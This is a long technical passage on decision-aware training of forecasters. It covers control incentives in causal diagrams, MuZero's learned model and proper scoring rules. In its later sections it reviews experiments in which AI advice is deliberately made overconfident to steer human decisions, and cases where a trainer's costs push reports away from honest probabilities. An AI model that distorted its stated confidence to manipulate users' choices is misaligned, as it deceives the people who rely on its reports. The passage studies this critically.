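They also prove that a diagram of causes and effects is enough to tell whether a control incentive on $X$ is possible. It is possible exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the utility. In the town example, decision-aware training creates the chain report → evacuation → cost, and accuracy-only training does not. If the report could change the river, chains would lead from the report through the river to both the town's cost and the accuracy score, so a control incentive on the river would be possible under both kinds of training.

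The test shows that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and its result depends on drawing the diagram correctly. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a content recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts, so that it gains nothing by changing users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues object that developers usually build such a model from records of past users. If recommendations changed those users' opinions, the predictions already reflect that effect, and the recommender's training can still adapt to it.

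The town's cost table can have the same weakness. If the developer re-estimates it from the bills of evacuations the forecaster triggered, the effects of the forecaster's reports could feed back into training. The forecaster can't influence a table that an accountant drew up in advance.

The result also depends on which variables the diagram includes. If an analyst left the town's cost out of the diagram, the procedure in *Discovering Agents* would label the causes of that cost as utilities. The forecaster would then appear to pursue evacuations for their own sake.

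### An accurate forecaster with a maximizer on top

Composition is a trivial claim about the forecaster, but the combined system can have incentives that neither part has alone. Kenton and colleagues show this with the actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the reward of each action and is scored on squared error. The actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward, so the system is an accuracy-trained forecaster combined with a maximizer.

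Modeling only the critic as an agent reveals no control incentive on the state of the world or on the reward, because the critic's prediction does not affect its score through either one. Kenton and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect because the system as a whole is trying to influence both. The control incentives appear when they merge the actor and critic into a single decision.

The town's equivalent is a forecaster of costs that is regularly retrained for accuracy, with a rule that picks the cheaper action. Together they form an agent that pursues low costs, as the town wants. A safety analysis of the forecaster alone would miss this. However, showing that the combination pursues low costs would not show that any of the forecasts were distorted.

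### Four hard cases

Composition holds in all four of the cases below.

| Case | Do costs or goals shape the reports? | Is the frozen model an agent? | What utility does the model have with its training process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model read by a farmer | No | No | Accuracy |
| Newsvendor's quantile forecast | Yes, they set the question | No | The newsvendor's profit |
| Lookup table trained on decision loss | Yes, they can distort the answer | No | The town's cost |
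| MuZero's learned model | Yes, they select what it predicts | No | Accuracy about rewards, values and moves |

The farmer uses the forecast to decide whether to cut hay. She does all the maximizing herself, and she can change her rule without affecting the model. The answer would change if the weather service adjusted its model whenever farmers complained about ruined hay. The farmers' losses would then help shape the model, even if no training loss ever included them.

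A newsvendor decides each morning how many newspapers to buy. Suppose each missed sale costs 3 and each unsold copy costs 1. The best order is the 75% quantile of demand, the number that demand stays below on three days in four. If demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, he should order 75. If unsold copies also cost 3, he should order 50. A forecaster trained on his costs would therefore output 75 in the first case and 50 in the second, although demand is the same.

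This passes the test for action-shaping, and the output is itself the number of copies to order. But both outputs are honest estimates, one of the 75% quantile of demand and the other of the median. The costs determine which quantile is reported without distorting the estimate. The harm would come from mislabeling the output, since a reader who took 75 to be the average demand would be wrong by 25 copies.

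The lookup table stores one number for each of ten kinds of morning, and a program selects the numbers that minimize the town's cost on old records. The table can therefore store 0.95 where the evidence supports 0.30. Together, the table and the program are an agent by the definition in *Discovering Agents*, because changing the town's rule in the program would change the numbers. If the real town changed its rule and nobody updated the program, the numbers would stay the same.

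So a system can be an agent in this sense without planning or any understanding of rivers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that other accounts of goal-directedness require much more, including planning and self-awareness. Whether a trained network could have goals of its own is a separate question.

Some forecasters could pass the test even when frozen. Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to recognize as agents because we can tell them that their actions will have different consequences. We can tell a forecaster that reads text the same thing. Suppose its input includes the town's threshold, and the reported flood probability changes when someone edits only the threshold. If the change disappears when the input states that nobody will act on the forecast, the frozen forecaster is itself an agent. A table whose only inputs are rainfall and river level could never respond this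 way.

### MuZero's learned model

MuZero, the program introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), plays games without being given their rules. One network turns the screen or board into a latent state, a list of numbers with no preset meaning. A second takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state and the reward. A third takes a latent state and predicts its value, meaning the total future reward, and the probability of choosing each move. The program searches through possible sequences of moves in this learned model and picks an action.

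MuZero trains its networks by replaying part of a real game for a few steps and comparing its predictions with the rewards received, later estimates of value and the moves the search favoured. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that no part of the loss requires a latent state to reproduce what was on the screen.

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives the theory behind such models. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, the Bellman update is

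$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(x) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r + \gamma\, v(x')\,\big],$$

the expected immediate reward $r$ plus the value of the next state $x'$, discounted by a factor $\gamma$. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them. A model of the river could ignore the colour of the water and still be value equivalent to one that included it, which frees a limited model to represent what matters for planning. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) develops a version that drops the set of functions and asks only that the model give each policy in the set its true long-run value.

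MuZero's model therefore resembles the newsvendor's forecast, because in both the goal selects what to predict and the loss then rewards predicting it correctly. When frozen, the model doesn't qualify as an agent, even with its search attached, because it would go on predicting the old effects if someone reversed the controls of a game. The definition is thus a poor guide to how capable or dangerous a system is, since a planner that plays Go at a superhuman level fails the test, while a ten-number table combined with the program that fits it passes.

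The design doesn't guarantee correct predictions, even of the selected quantities. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted rewards almost perfectly one or two steps ahead, but the errors grew with the horizon, even for the policy that had collected the training data. The errors were larger for sequences of actions that this policy was unlikely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also evaluated the better policies that the same agents learned later poorly.

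He and colleagues then ran the search without the learned move probabilities that normally guide it. This worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but much worse than search with the true rules, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. They conclude that the move probabilities keep the search in places where the model is accurate. Someone who used such a model to answer general questions would get the worst answers about actions the agent rarely takes, which may be the actions of most interest in safety work.

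These were small experiments with the original loss, and He and colleagues warn against generalizing to systems with additional losses. Later work found milder problems. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a network that converts latent states back into pictures. Its 9x9 Go boards were accurate for a few moves ahead and blurred after about twenty, while its Atari images became inaccurate sooner. Planning made up for much of the error, although very large searches could still weaken play. But this training rewarded the model for reproducing observations, so the results are weak evidence about what the original MuZero keeps.

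A result in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) is more worrying for anyone who wants honest probabilities. The paper proves that MuZero-style losses can have the wrong minimum when the model is stochastic, because they compare one sample from the model with one sample from the world and so also penalize variation in the model's predictions.

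If a flood in the town has a value of −100, a dry day has a value of 0, and the true flood probability is 0.30, then a model that predicts a flood with probability $q$ has an expected loss of $3000 + 4000q$. The loss is 4,200 when the model predicts the true 0.30 and only 3,000 when it never predicts a flood. Voelcker and colleagues fix this part of the problem by drawing at least two samples from the model and subtracting their estimated variance, which moves the minimum back to 0.30. A deterministic model avoids the problem altogether because it can predict a single state worth −30, but then it has no flood probability to report.

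## When a decision loss rewards an honest forecast

On days with a true flood probability of 0.30, the honest report tied for the lowest decision loss whenever the developer trained on the town's exact costs. Training favoured other numbers only after the developer smoothed the decision or replaced the loss. A short proof shows that, under a few conditions, the honest report ties for the lowest loss with any costs and any set of actions. Much of the dispute over decision-aware training is about how often those conditions hold.

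### Proper and strictly proper scores

A scoring rule scores a forecast according to the outcome. The score can be a reward or a penalty. The losses in the town are penalties, so a lower score is better. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, describe the setting as a game against Nature. The forecaster announces a distribution $Q$, Nature reveals the outcome $y$, and the forecaster receives a penalty $S(Q,y)$. A forecaster who believes $P$ expects a penalty equal to the average of $S(Q,y)$ over outcomes drawn from $P$. The rule is proper if announcing $P$ minimizes this expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other announcement does.

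The definition of a proper loss applies to a trained model even if the model has no beliefs in the ordinary sense. The average training loss over many records of similar days is an expected penalty, where $P$ is the share of those days on which the river flooded. With a proper loss, this average is lowest when the model reports that share, though other reports may give the same average.

The two best-known strictly proper rules are the Brier score, which is squared error applied to a probability, and the log score:

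$$\text{Brier}(q,y) = (q-y)^2, \qquad \text{Log}(q,y) = -y\ln q-(1-y)\ln(1-q).$$

If the true probability is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected Brier score is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$. The forecast affects only the second term, which is zero only when $q = p$. The expected log score exceeds its minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the forecast. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is also zero only when the two match.

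A score can look sensible and still be improper. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) gives the example of absolute error, the distance between the forecast probability and the outcome. The table gives the expected value of four scores when the true probability is 0.30.

| Report | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error | Town's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | infinite | 0.30 | 30 |
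| 0.15 | 0.233 | 0.683 | 0.36 | 30 |
| 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.42 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 0.633 | 2.112 | 0.68 | 20 |

The river floods on three such days in ten, yet a report of 0 gives the lowest average absolute error. A forecaster trained on absolute error would learn to report 0 whenever the probability of a flood was below one half and 1 whenever it was above. The town's average cost, by contrast, is never lower for a wrong probability than for the right one.

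### Why the utility score is proper

A utility score pays the forecaster whatever the decision-maker gained by acting on the forecast. The town's decision loss is the same thing with the sign reversed. Let $f(a,y)$ be the cost of action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and let $a_Q$ be the action with the lowest expected cost if $Q$ is true. Statisticians call $a_Q$ the Bayes act. The forecaster's penalty for reporting $Q$ is $f(a_Q,y)$, and if the truth is $P$,

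$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\,f(a_Q,y)\;\ge\;\min_a\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\,f(a,y)\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\,f(a_P,y).$$

The left side is the expected penalty for reporting $Q$, and the right side is the expected penalty for the honest report. The inequality holds because no action can beat the best one, and the equality holds because an honest report leads the user to that best action. Dawid and Musio give this argument and conclude that virtually any decision problem yields a proper scoring rule.

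The proof relies on four assumptions about the forecast and its user:

- The forecaster reports a full distribution, so the user can work out the Bayes act.
- The user then takes that act.
- The costs in the penalty are the same costs that the user minimizes.
- The distribution $P$ is the same whichever action the user takes.

The last of these is why the result applies to cases like the town's, where an evacuation does not affect the river. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls the result well known for forecasts that affect the action but not the outcome.

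Brehmer and Gneiting use the same construction to repair improper scores. For each belief, they find the report that minimizes the improper score's expected value, then score the forecaster as if it had made that report. Applied to absolute error, this "properization" gives the zero–one loss, which is 1 for a wrong yes-or-no call and 0 for a right one. The forecaster no longer has a reason to push its report towards 0 or 1, because the scoring rule already makes that adjustment.

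Conversely, *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) proves that every proper score comes from some decision problem. The proof, which is almost trivial, treats the choice of which forecast to announce as the decision and the score as the loss. Proper scores and exact decision losses are therefore the same mathematical class, so a developer who wants to know whether a decision loss protects honesty needs a finer test than whether it is proper.

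### Honesty permitted but not required

The town's loss is proper but not strictly proper. When the true probability is 0.30, every report above 0.2 has the same expected cost as the honest one, 20. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) point out in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that a choice between two actions always produces this kind of scoring rule, with one score for every report below a threshold and another for every report above it.

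A graph of expected penalty against the true probability of a flood shows the difference between a proper and a strictly proper score. Each report is a straight line, because its expected penalty changes in proportion to the probability. The lowest penalty that any report can achieve at each probability forms a curve, and no line goes below it. For the Brier score this curve is $p(1-p)$, which bends everywhere, so each report's line touches it only where the report equals the true probability. For the town, the curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 20 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.2 and is flat after that. The reports 0.30 and 0.95 share one flat line, which lies along the curve from 0.2 to 1. As Boutilier (2011) puts it in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, a score is strictly proper exactly when its curve has no straight stretches.

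Ties like these are common in ordinary machine learning. The misclassification rate, the share of cases a classifier gets wrong, is the town's loss with the threshold moved to 0.5. According to Brehmer and Gneiting, it is the most frequently used measure for yes-or-no classification. Reports of 0.60 and 0.99 score the same under it, even when the evidence supports 0.60. A developer who trains only for "accuracy" in this sense therefore leaves the forecaster as free to misreport as the town's loss does.

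The pattern carries over to larger planning problems with linear costs. Liu's tutorial shows that the best decision depends only on the average cost of each option, so a forecaster that reports honest averages minimizes the decision loss. The extra regret from reporting something else equals the regret of that report measured against the true averages, which is zero whenever the report and the true averages lead to the same decision. Liu also shows that moving a forecast further from the truth in a fixed direction can leave the loss unchanged but never lowers it. In the town, lowering the report from 0.30 to 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 gives costs of 20, 20, 30 and 30.

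### Adding a strictly proper score

Adding squared error to the town's exact costs left 0.30 as the only best report, and the same repair works for any decision loss that meets the four assumptions. Let $S$ be strictly proper and let $\lambda$ be any positive number. For every report $Q$ other than $P$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[f(a_Q,y) + \lambda S(Q,y)\big] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_P\big[f(a_P,y) + \lambda S(P,y)\big],$$

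because the first part of the left side is at least as large as its counterpart on the right, and the second part is strictly larger. The sum is therefore strictly proper however small $\lambda$ is. With the Brier score and $\lambda = 0.01$, the expected loss is 20.0021 for a report of 0.30 and 20.0063 for a report of 0.95. When the action can change the outcome, Boeken and colleagues have to cap the size of the added score, but no cap is needed here.

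When the honest forecast is 0.30, reporting 0.95 instead adds only 0.0042 to an expected loss of about 20. That difference is enough to prove that the loss rewards honesty, but a single wrong decision easily outweighs it. Reporting 0.15 on such a day adds 10 to the town's expected loss, about as much as 2,400 reports of 0.95 add. A developer choosing between two finished models by expected loss would therefore prefer one that always reported 0.95 to one that reported an honest 0.30 on all but one day in 2,000 and 0.15 on that day.

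The exact decision loss has no gradient, so a developer who trains on the sum by gradient descent is in effect training only for accuracy, and more slowly if $\lambda$ is small. Smoothing the town's costs lets them influence training but makes that part of the loss improper, so the theorem no longer covers the sum.

### Schervish's mixture of thresholds

Training the forecaster on more decisions can also make it honest again, without adding an accuracy score. For example, on a day when the true probability of a flood is 0.30, three users would each lose 100 if a flood caught them unprepared. The town pays 20 to protect itself, a school pays 35 and a hospital pays 50, so they act when the forecast probability is above 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5 respectively.

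| Report | Town | School | Hospital | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 80 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 80 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 35 | 30 | 85 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 35 | 50 | 105 |

If the loss included only the town, any report above 0.2 would be best. Once it includes the school and the hospital, only reports between 0.2 and 0.35 are best. With 99 users whose thresholds run from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, only reports between 0.29 and 0.31 would be. Each new threshold adds a bend to the curve of lowest costs, and with enough bends the curve has no straight stretches left.

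Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, took this to its limit. His method of comparing forecasters includes all proper scoring rules and all simple two-decision problems as special cases. In the notation of Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, the result for yes-or-no events is

$$S(q,y) = \int_0^1 S_\theta(q,y)\,dH(\theta).$$

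Here $S_\theta$ is the loss of a user with threshold $\theta$, which is $2\theta$ for a false alarm and $2(1-\theta)$ for a miss. The measure $H$ sets the weight on each threshold. At $\theta = 0.2$ the two losses are 0.4 and 1.6, so the town's regrets of 20 and 80 are these losses multiplied by 50. Under technical conditions that Dimitriadis and colleagues call immaterial in practice, every proper score is a weighted mixture of the losses $S_\theta$. Conversely, every such mixture is proper, and it is strictly proper if almost every threshold has positive weight.

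Equal weight on all thresholds gives the Brier score. If the river stays low, a report of $q$ causes a false alarm for every user whose threshold is below $q$, and their penalties add up to $\int_0^q 2\theta\,d\theta = q^2$. If the river floods, users with thresholds above $q$ are caught at home, and their penalties add up to $(1-q)^2$. When the true probability is 0.30, a report of 0.95 misleads exactly the users with thresholds between 0.30 and 0.95. Their combined expected regret is $0.65^2 = 0.4225$, which is the gap between the two Brier scores in the first table.

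So squared error is a decision loss for a population of users with every possible threshold. The log score is the loss for a different population, whose weight at threshold $\theta$ is proportional to $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$ and so concentrates on users who act at very low or very high probabilities. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining probability forecasts, checked this numerically. In one simulated setting, averaging the forecasts fell short of the best possible result in a betting game by 0.0891 bits a round, both when calculated directly from the bets and when calculated by adding up the excess losses at every threshold.

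The repair from the previous subsection adds squared error to the town's loss. The town's loss puts all its weight on the threshold 0.2, and squared error weights all thresholds equally. Their sum therefore gives every threshold some weight and 0.2 the most, so a developer can prioritize the town without ignoring users who act at other thresholds.

The choice of weights matters once forecasts are imperfect. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare four agencies' forecasts of solar flares. A Korean forecast beat one from Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193, but had an infinite log score, because the log score gives an unlimited penalty to a forecast that rules out something that then happens. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected that the log score treats such a mistake as "an unforgivable sin". Plotting the loss at each threshold avoids choosing weights. The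 forecast from the US weather agency NOAA had a lower loss than the Korean one at every threshold, so any user should prefer it. The same plot would reveal a forecaster trained only for the town, because a model that reported 0.95 whenever the true probability was 0.30 would look faultless at a threshold of 0.2 but poor at 0.5.

Training on many decisions restores the incentive for accuracy only if the decisions have different thresholds. A hundred towns that all evacuate above 0.2 provide no more incentive than one. The forecaster must also give every user the same number. If its input identifies the user, it can learn one report for the town and another for the hospital. Each report then only has to fall on the right side of one threshold, so an inaccurate report on that side again scores as well as an accurate one. A forecasting service that tailors its answers to each customer could have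 this problem even with thousands of customers.

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) notes that scores for events with three or more outcomes, unlike those for two, have no comparably small set of simple building blocks, because the simplest scores come arbitrarily close to every other score in the class. For a quantity such as the height of the river, though, a developer can ask a yes-or-no question at each height ("will it stay below 3 metres?") and add up the Brier scores. The result is the continuous ranked probability score, a widely used proper score for whole distributions.

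### Where the guarantee breaks

One probability fully describes the distribution for a yes-or-no event, but for other quantities a single number leaves out information that matters when the loss is non-linear. Suppose one river will certainly rise to 3 metres, while another has an even chance of staying at 0 or reaching 6. The average is 3 metres in both cases. A town behind a 4-metre wall should stay in the first case, but in the second it faces a 50% chance of losing 100 and should pay 20 to leave. If the forecaster may report only an expected height, and the town evacuates when that number is above 4, then in the second case a report of 5 metres gets a strictly better decision loss than the honest average of 3.

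The newsvendor's costs have the same effect. When a missed sale costs him three times as much as an unsold copy, ordering the average demand of 50 costs him 50 a day and ordering 75 costs 37.5, so a forecaster that must label its output "average demand" gets a lower loss by reporting 75. Labeling the output honestly fixes the problem here, but Liu cites counterexamples with several products in which no single estimate of demand leads to the best order. In those cases, the forecaster has to supply more of the distribution.

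**A model too simple to be right everywhere.** A proper score ranks the honest report first, but a model may not be able to produce that report. Suppose the river stands at 1 metre on half of all mornings and 4 metres on the rest, with true flood probabilities of 0.25 and 0.40, and the model can only multiply the level by one adjustable number. A multiplier of about 0.109 gives the lowest squared error, with reports of 0.11 and 0.44. The town then wrongly stays home on the low mornings. A multiplier just above 0.2 corrects that mistake and lowers the average cost from 22.5 to 20, but the model then reports more than 0.80 on the high mornings, when the true probability is 0.40.

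Adding a little squared error doesn't help, because no setting of this model gives honest forecasts on both kinds of morning. The weight on squared error has to exceed about 35 for the more accurate multiplier to have the lower combined loss. So the claim that any positive weight is enough holds only for a model that can represent the truth. This is awkward for decision-aware training, which has the most to offer when the model is limited. Liu notes that it can outperform accuracy-only training when the model class doesn't contain the truth, but can learn less efficiently when it does.

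The proof requires the penalty to equal the loss from the user's best action. Surrogate losses can break this condition. The smoothed loss penalizes the forecaster for partial evacuations that the town would never carry out, and the SPO+ penalty doesn't correspond to any action the town takes, so neither is guaranteed to reward an honest forecast.

A related result in Brehmer and Gneiting explains why the loss learned by Shah and colleagues favoured a report of about 0.46. Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes the score improper unless the weight is constant. The best report is then the true distribution multiplied by the weights and rescaled. With weights of 65 for a flood and 33 for a dry day, a true flood probability of 0.30 gives a best report of $19.5/(19.5+23.1)$, or about 0.46.

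**The trainer and the user may have different costs.** Suppose the developer's cost table puts an evacuation at 40 because it includes lost business that the town ignores, while the town still evacuates when the forecast is above 0.2. On days when the true probability is 0.30, the loss then favours a report below 0.2 over the honest one, as it did when the price of evacuating rose but the town's threshold stayed fixed. Of the failures described so far, this one most resembles steering, because the developer's preference overrides the town's through a number the town takes to be a probability.

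Boutilier studied this problem for human experts. In his example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain before choosing between a park and a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. An ordinary proper score doesn't guarantee honesty, because the forecaster also gains if the mayor chooses the hall. Boutilier's scheme pays a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gained from the mayor's decision. He proves that every payment scheme that makes honesty optimal has this form. The mayor has to know the forecaster's stake, but only approximately. If she knows the forecaster's benefit from each decision to within a range of width $\delta$, the forecaster can gain at most $2\delta$ by lying.

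Without the deduction, the forecaster's misreports are concentrated near the threshold. Suppose its penalty is 100 times its squared error and it gains 1 whenever the town evacuates. Raising its report from $p$ to 0.2 adds $100(0.2-p)^2$ to its expected penalty, which is less than 1 whenever $p$ is above 0.10. It will therefore report 0.2, and the town will evacuate, on every day when $p$ is between 0.10 and 0.2. The town's expected loss from this is up to 10 when $p$ is near 0.10 and almost nothing when $p$ is near 0.2, where evacuating and staying are about equally good for it.

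The proof also assumes that users read the forecast correctly and that their actions don't change the outcome. Either assumption can fail after deployment, whatever loss the developer chose.

### Whether decision losses are improper

The exact loss of a user who acts optimally on a full forecast is proper, so it is false to say in general that decision losses are improper. Brehmer and Gneiting made the same correction about misclassification error, which they defend as proper "contrary to recent claims of impropriety in the blogosphere". But the loss from one decision is not strictly proper if the user chooses from a finite list of actions, because many different forecasts then lead to the same action and get the same score.

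A forecaster cannot lower such a loss by misleading the user it was trained for. Boutilier observes that when an expert's interests match the decision-maker's, the expert would consider only misreports that cannot change the decision. In the flood example, reporting 0.95 does not increase the town's loss, but it adds 20 to the loss of the hospital that reads the same bulletin.

For trained models, however, improper losses are probably the norm. Gradient training on all-or-nothing decisions needs a surrogate loss, and developers usually turn to decision-aware training because their model is limited, so two of the conditions tend to fail together. The resulting forecasts may be slightly off or useless, depending on the surrogate and the model. A developer can check how far off they are by testing the forecaster at thresholds not used in training.

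## When exaggeration leads to better decisions

The proof that an exact decision loss never penalises honesty assumes that the user takes the best action for the forecast. Suppose that, after several false alarms, the town leaves only when the forecast is 0.4 or higher, although the costs are unchanged and residents should still leave whenever the probability is above 0.2. The developer knows how the town behaves and trains the forecaster on that behaviour. The table shows the results for days with a true flood probability of 0.30.

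| Report | Town's response | Expected cost to the town | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | stays | 30 | 0.21 |
| 0.40 | evacuates | 20 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | evacuates | 20 | 0.633 |

The honest report no longer ties for the lowest decision loss. Any report of 0.4 or more now has a lower decision loss, while squared error is still lowest at 0.30. The same conflict arises on every day with a true probability between 0.2 and 0.4. Even a perfect forecaster trained on the exact loss would exaggerate, so the conflict doesn't come from smoothing or from a weak model.

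Adding squared error to the loss is also a much weaker remedy here. When the town acted optimally, any positive weight on squared error made the honest report the only best one. Now, when the true probability is 0.30, a report of 0.40 saves the town 10 and adds only 0.01 to the squared error, so the weight has to exceed 1,000 to make the honest report best. At a true probability of 0.39, the weight has to exceed 190,000, and no finite weight is enough for every day.

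If the developer had assumed that the town evacuates when the forecast is above 0.2, the honest report would still have tied for first, and the real town's loss would have stayed at 30. Exaggeration helps only if people misuse forecasts in ways that a developer can predict.

### Experiments with overconfident advice

The main experiment supporting exaggeration is in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022). Crowd workers answered 32 two-choice questions on one of four subjects: the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or a person's income level. They marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw the AI's advice on the same scale and could then move their mark. The AI's advice was actually the average answer of an earlier group of people, and it was roughly calibrated.

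About half the time, people didn't change their answer at all. The researchers used these data to train two small neural networks, one to predict whether a person would respond to the advice and the other to predict how far the person would move. They then looked for the distortion of the advice that would make the predicted final answers as good as possible. If $A$ is the log odds of the calibrated advice, the person saw

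$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A|+\beta)}}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ leaves the advice unchanged. With both set to 1, advice of 0.60 becomes 0.80 and advice of 0.90 becomes 0.96. The formula never changes which answer the AI recommends. Gradient descent fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by passing the loss on the final answer back through the two networks. This was decision-aware training with a model of a person in place of the optimization step. The fitted $\beta$ was large, which made even hesitant advice look confident.

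The researchers then recruited 50 new people for each topic and randomly showed them either the original or the exaggerated advice. In the United States, exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all the topics. In Britain, where they repeated the experiment on two of the topics, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The combined improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the groups were small and the two British gains were very different.

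Exaggeration makes both right and wrong advice more persuasive, so it should help most when the adviser is much better than the person. In these experiments, the advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, while unaided people were right 64% to 73% of the time, and the gains were larger on the two subjects with the better advice. Participants also never learned which answers were right. Vodrahalli and colleagues say the methods are not currently suitable for practical use and accept that the AI in their experiments can mislead the user.

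In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) made an earlier argument for training an adviser on the final decision. They had no human participants and instead modelled a user who either accepts a recommendation or solves the problem alone. In their main setting, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. Solving the problem alone always gives the right answer, but the effort lowers the score by 0.5, so the user should accept a recommendation when its confidence is at least 0.75.

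Training on this team's expected payoff instead of the log score raised that payoff in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, usually with some loss of accuracy. But the payoff computed from actual right and wrong answers fell in 9 of the 12. For a linear model that predicted deaths in hospital, the expected payoff rose from 0.694 to 0.760 while the actual payoff fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

The form of the loss may explain part of this gap. Above the 0.75 threshold, the expected payoff is linear in the probability that the model gives to the true answer, which makes it a version of absolute error. If a recommendation has a 0.8 chance of being right, accepting it is worth 0.6 on average. The user accepts whether the model reports 0.8 or 1.0, but under the training loss the honest 0.8 scores only 0.36 on average and the 1.0 scores the full 0.6. Training can therefore raise the payoff computed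 in training by making the model more confident, without improving any decision. Bansal and colleagues find more high-confidence predictions after this training, though they attribute the gap to a general mismatch between training losses and evaluation measures.

### Evidence against, and later tests

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* that a fixed amount of overconfidence made an AI's advice less helpful. Their 126 participants matched photographs to cities with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points in the calibrated group, 7.2 in the overconfident group and 6.5 in the underconfident group. Only 26% of the overconfident group noticed that the AI was overconfident.

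The adviser in this study was weaker than the one in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments, and nobody had fitted the distortion to how people responded. Either difference could explain the opposite result. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people how well calibrated their AI was and gave them feedback. This time, 74% of the group with an overconfident AI recognised the problem, but the group also trusted the AI's predictions less, rejected more of its correct advice and did no better overall.

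*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) bases its distortion of forecasts on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk in which people treat low probabilities as higher than they are and high ones as lower. With the setting the paper uses for Americans, people treat a stated 0.90 as about 0.79, so a system should display 0.90 to get them to act on 0.79. In one test, 150 people said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity given a rain forecast. In another, 175 people decided on loans.

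Calibrating the model made almost no difference to how closely people's actions followed its predictions. Applying the distortion after calibration made people follow the predictions significantly more closely, while their stated trust stayed the same. The study measured only the correlation between predictions and actions, so this is evidence that the distortion influenced people, but not that it improved their decisions. The formula is designed for the average reader and can make decisions worse for others. For example, it would lower a flood forecast of 0.30 to about 0.26, which could make a town that already hesitates too long wait even longer.

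### How long an exaggeration works

People can learn to discount an exaggerated number. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's answer to a question about moving dots, together with its confidence, and asked whether the AI was right. The display contained no useful evidence, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence numbers meant. They found out after every trial whether they had judged correctly.

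Li and Steyvers found that nearly everyone could learn within 50 trials to correct for ordinary exaggeration in an AI's confidence, which preserves the order of the numbers. With an overconfident AI, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as the 86% in the group whose AI was not systematically over- or underconfident. But when high confidence signalled a wrong answer, 44% of people failed to adapt. Learning would be slower where feedback is late or rare, as it usually is for floods.

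Suppose the forecaster reports 0.40 on every day with a true flood probability between 0.2 and 0.4, and these probabilities are spread evenly over that range. A town that kept records would find that floods followed only 30% of those reports. It should still evacuate, since 30% is above its proper threshold of 20%, but it might conclude that the forecaster exaggerates and evacuate only at 0.5. If the developer then retrained on the town's new behaviour, the reports would rise to 0.5. Each round would move the reports further from the true probabilities without improving the town's decisions over the previous round.

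Exaggeration may have a side effect, because *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own judgment moves towards the AI's stated confidence. This made people who were already overconfident, but less so than the AI, worse at judging their own accuracy.

### Better decisions from an honest number

A forecast can also fail to help because the user knows something that the forecaster doesn't. For example, the town might employ river watchers. On days with a forecast of 0.30, floods might follow 10% of the time when the watchers are calm and 50% of the time when they are worried. The forecast is calibrated across all these days, but it is too high when the watchers are calm and too low when they are worried.

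The remedy in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) is to calibrate the forecast separately for each level of the user's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. The forecaster would then report 0.10 when the user is calm and 0.50 when the user is worried. Like an exaggeration, the adjusted number depends on the user, but it is an honest probability that takes the user's confidence into account.

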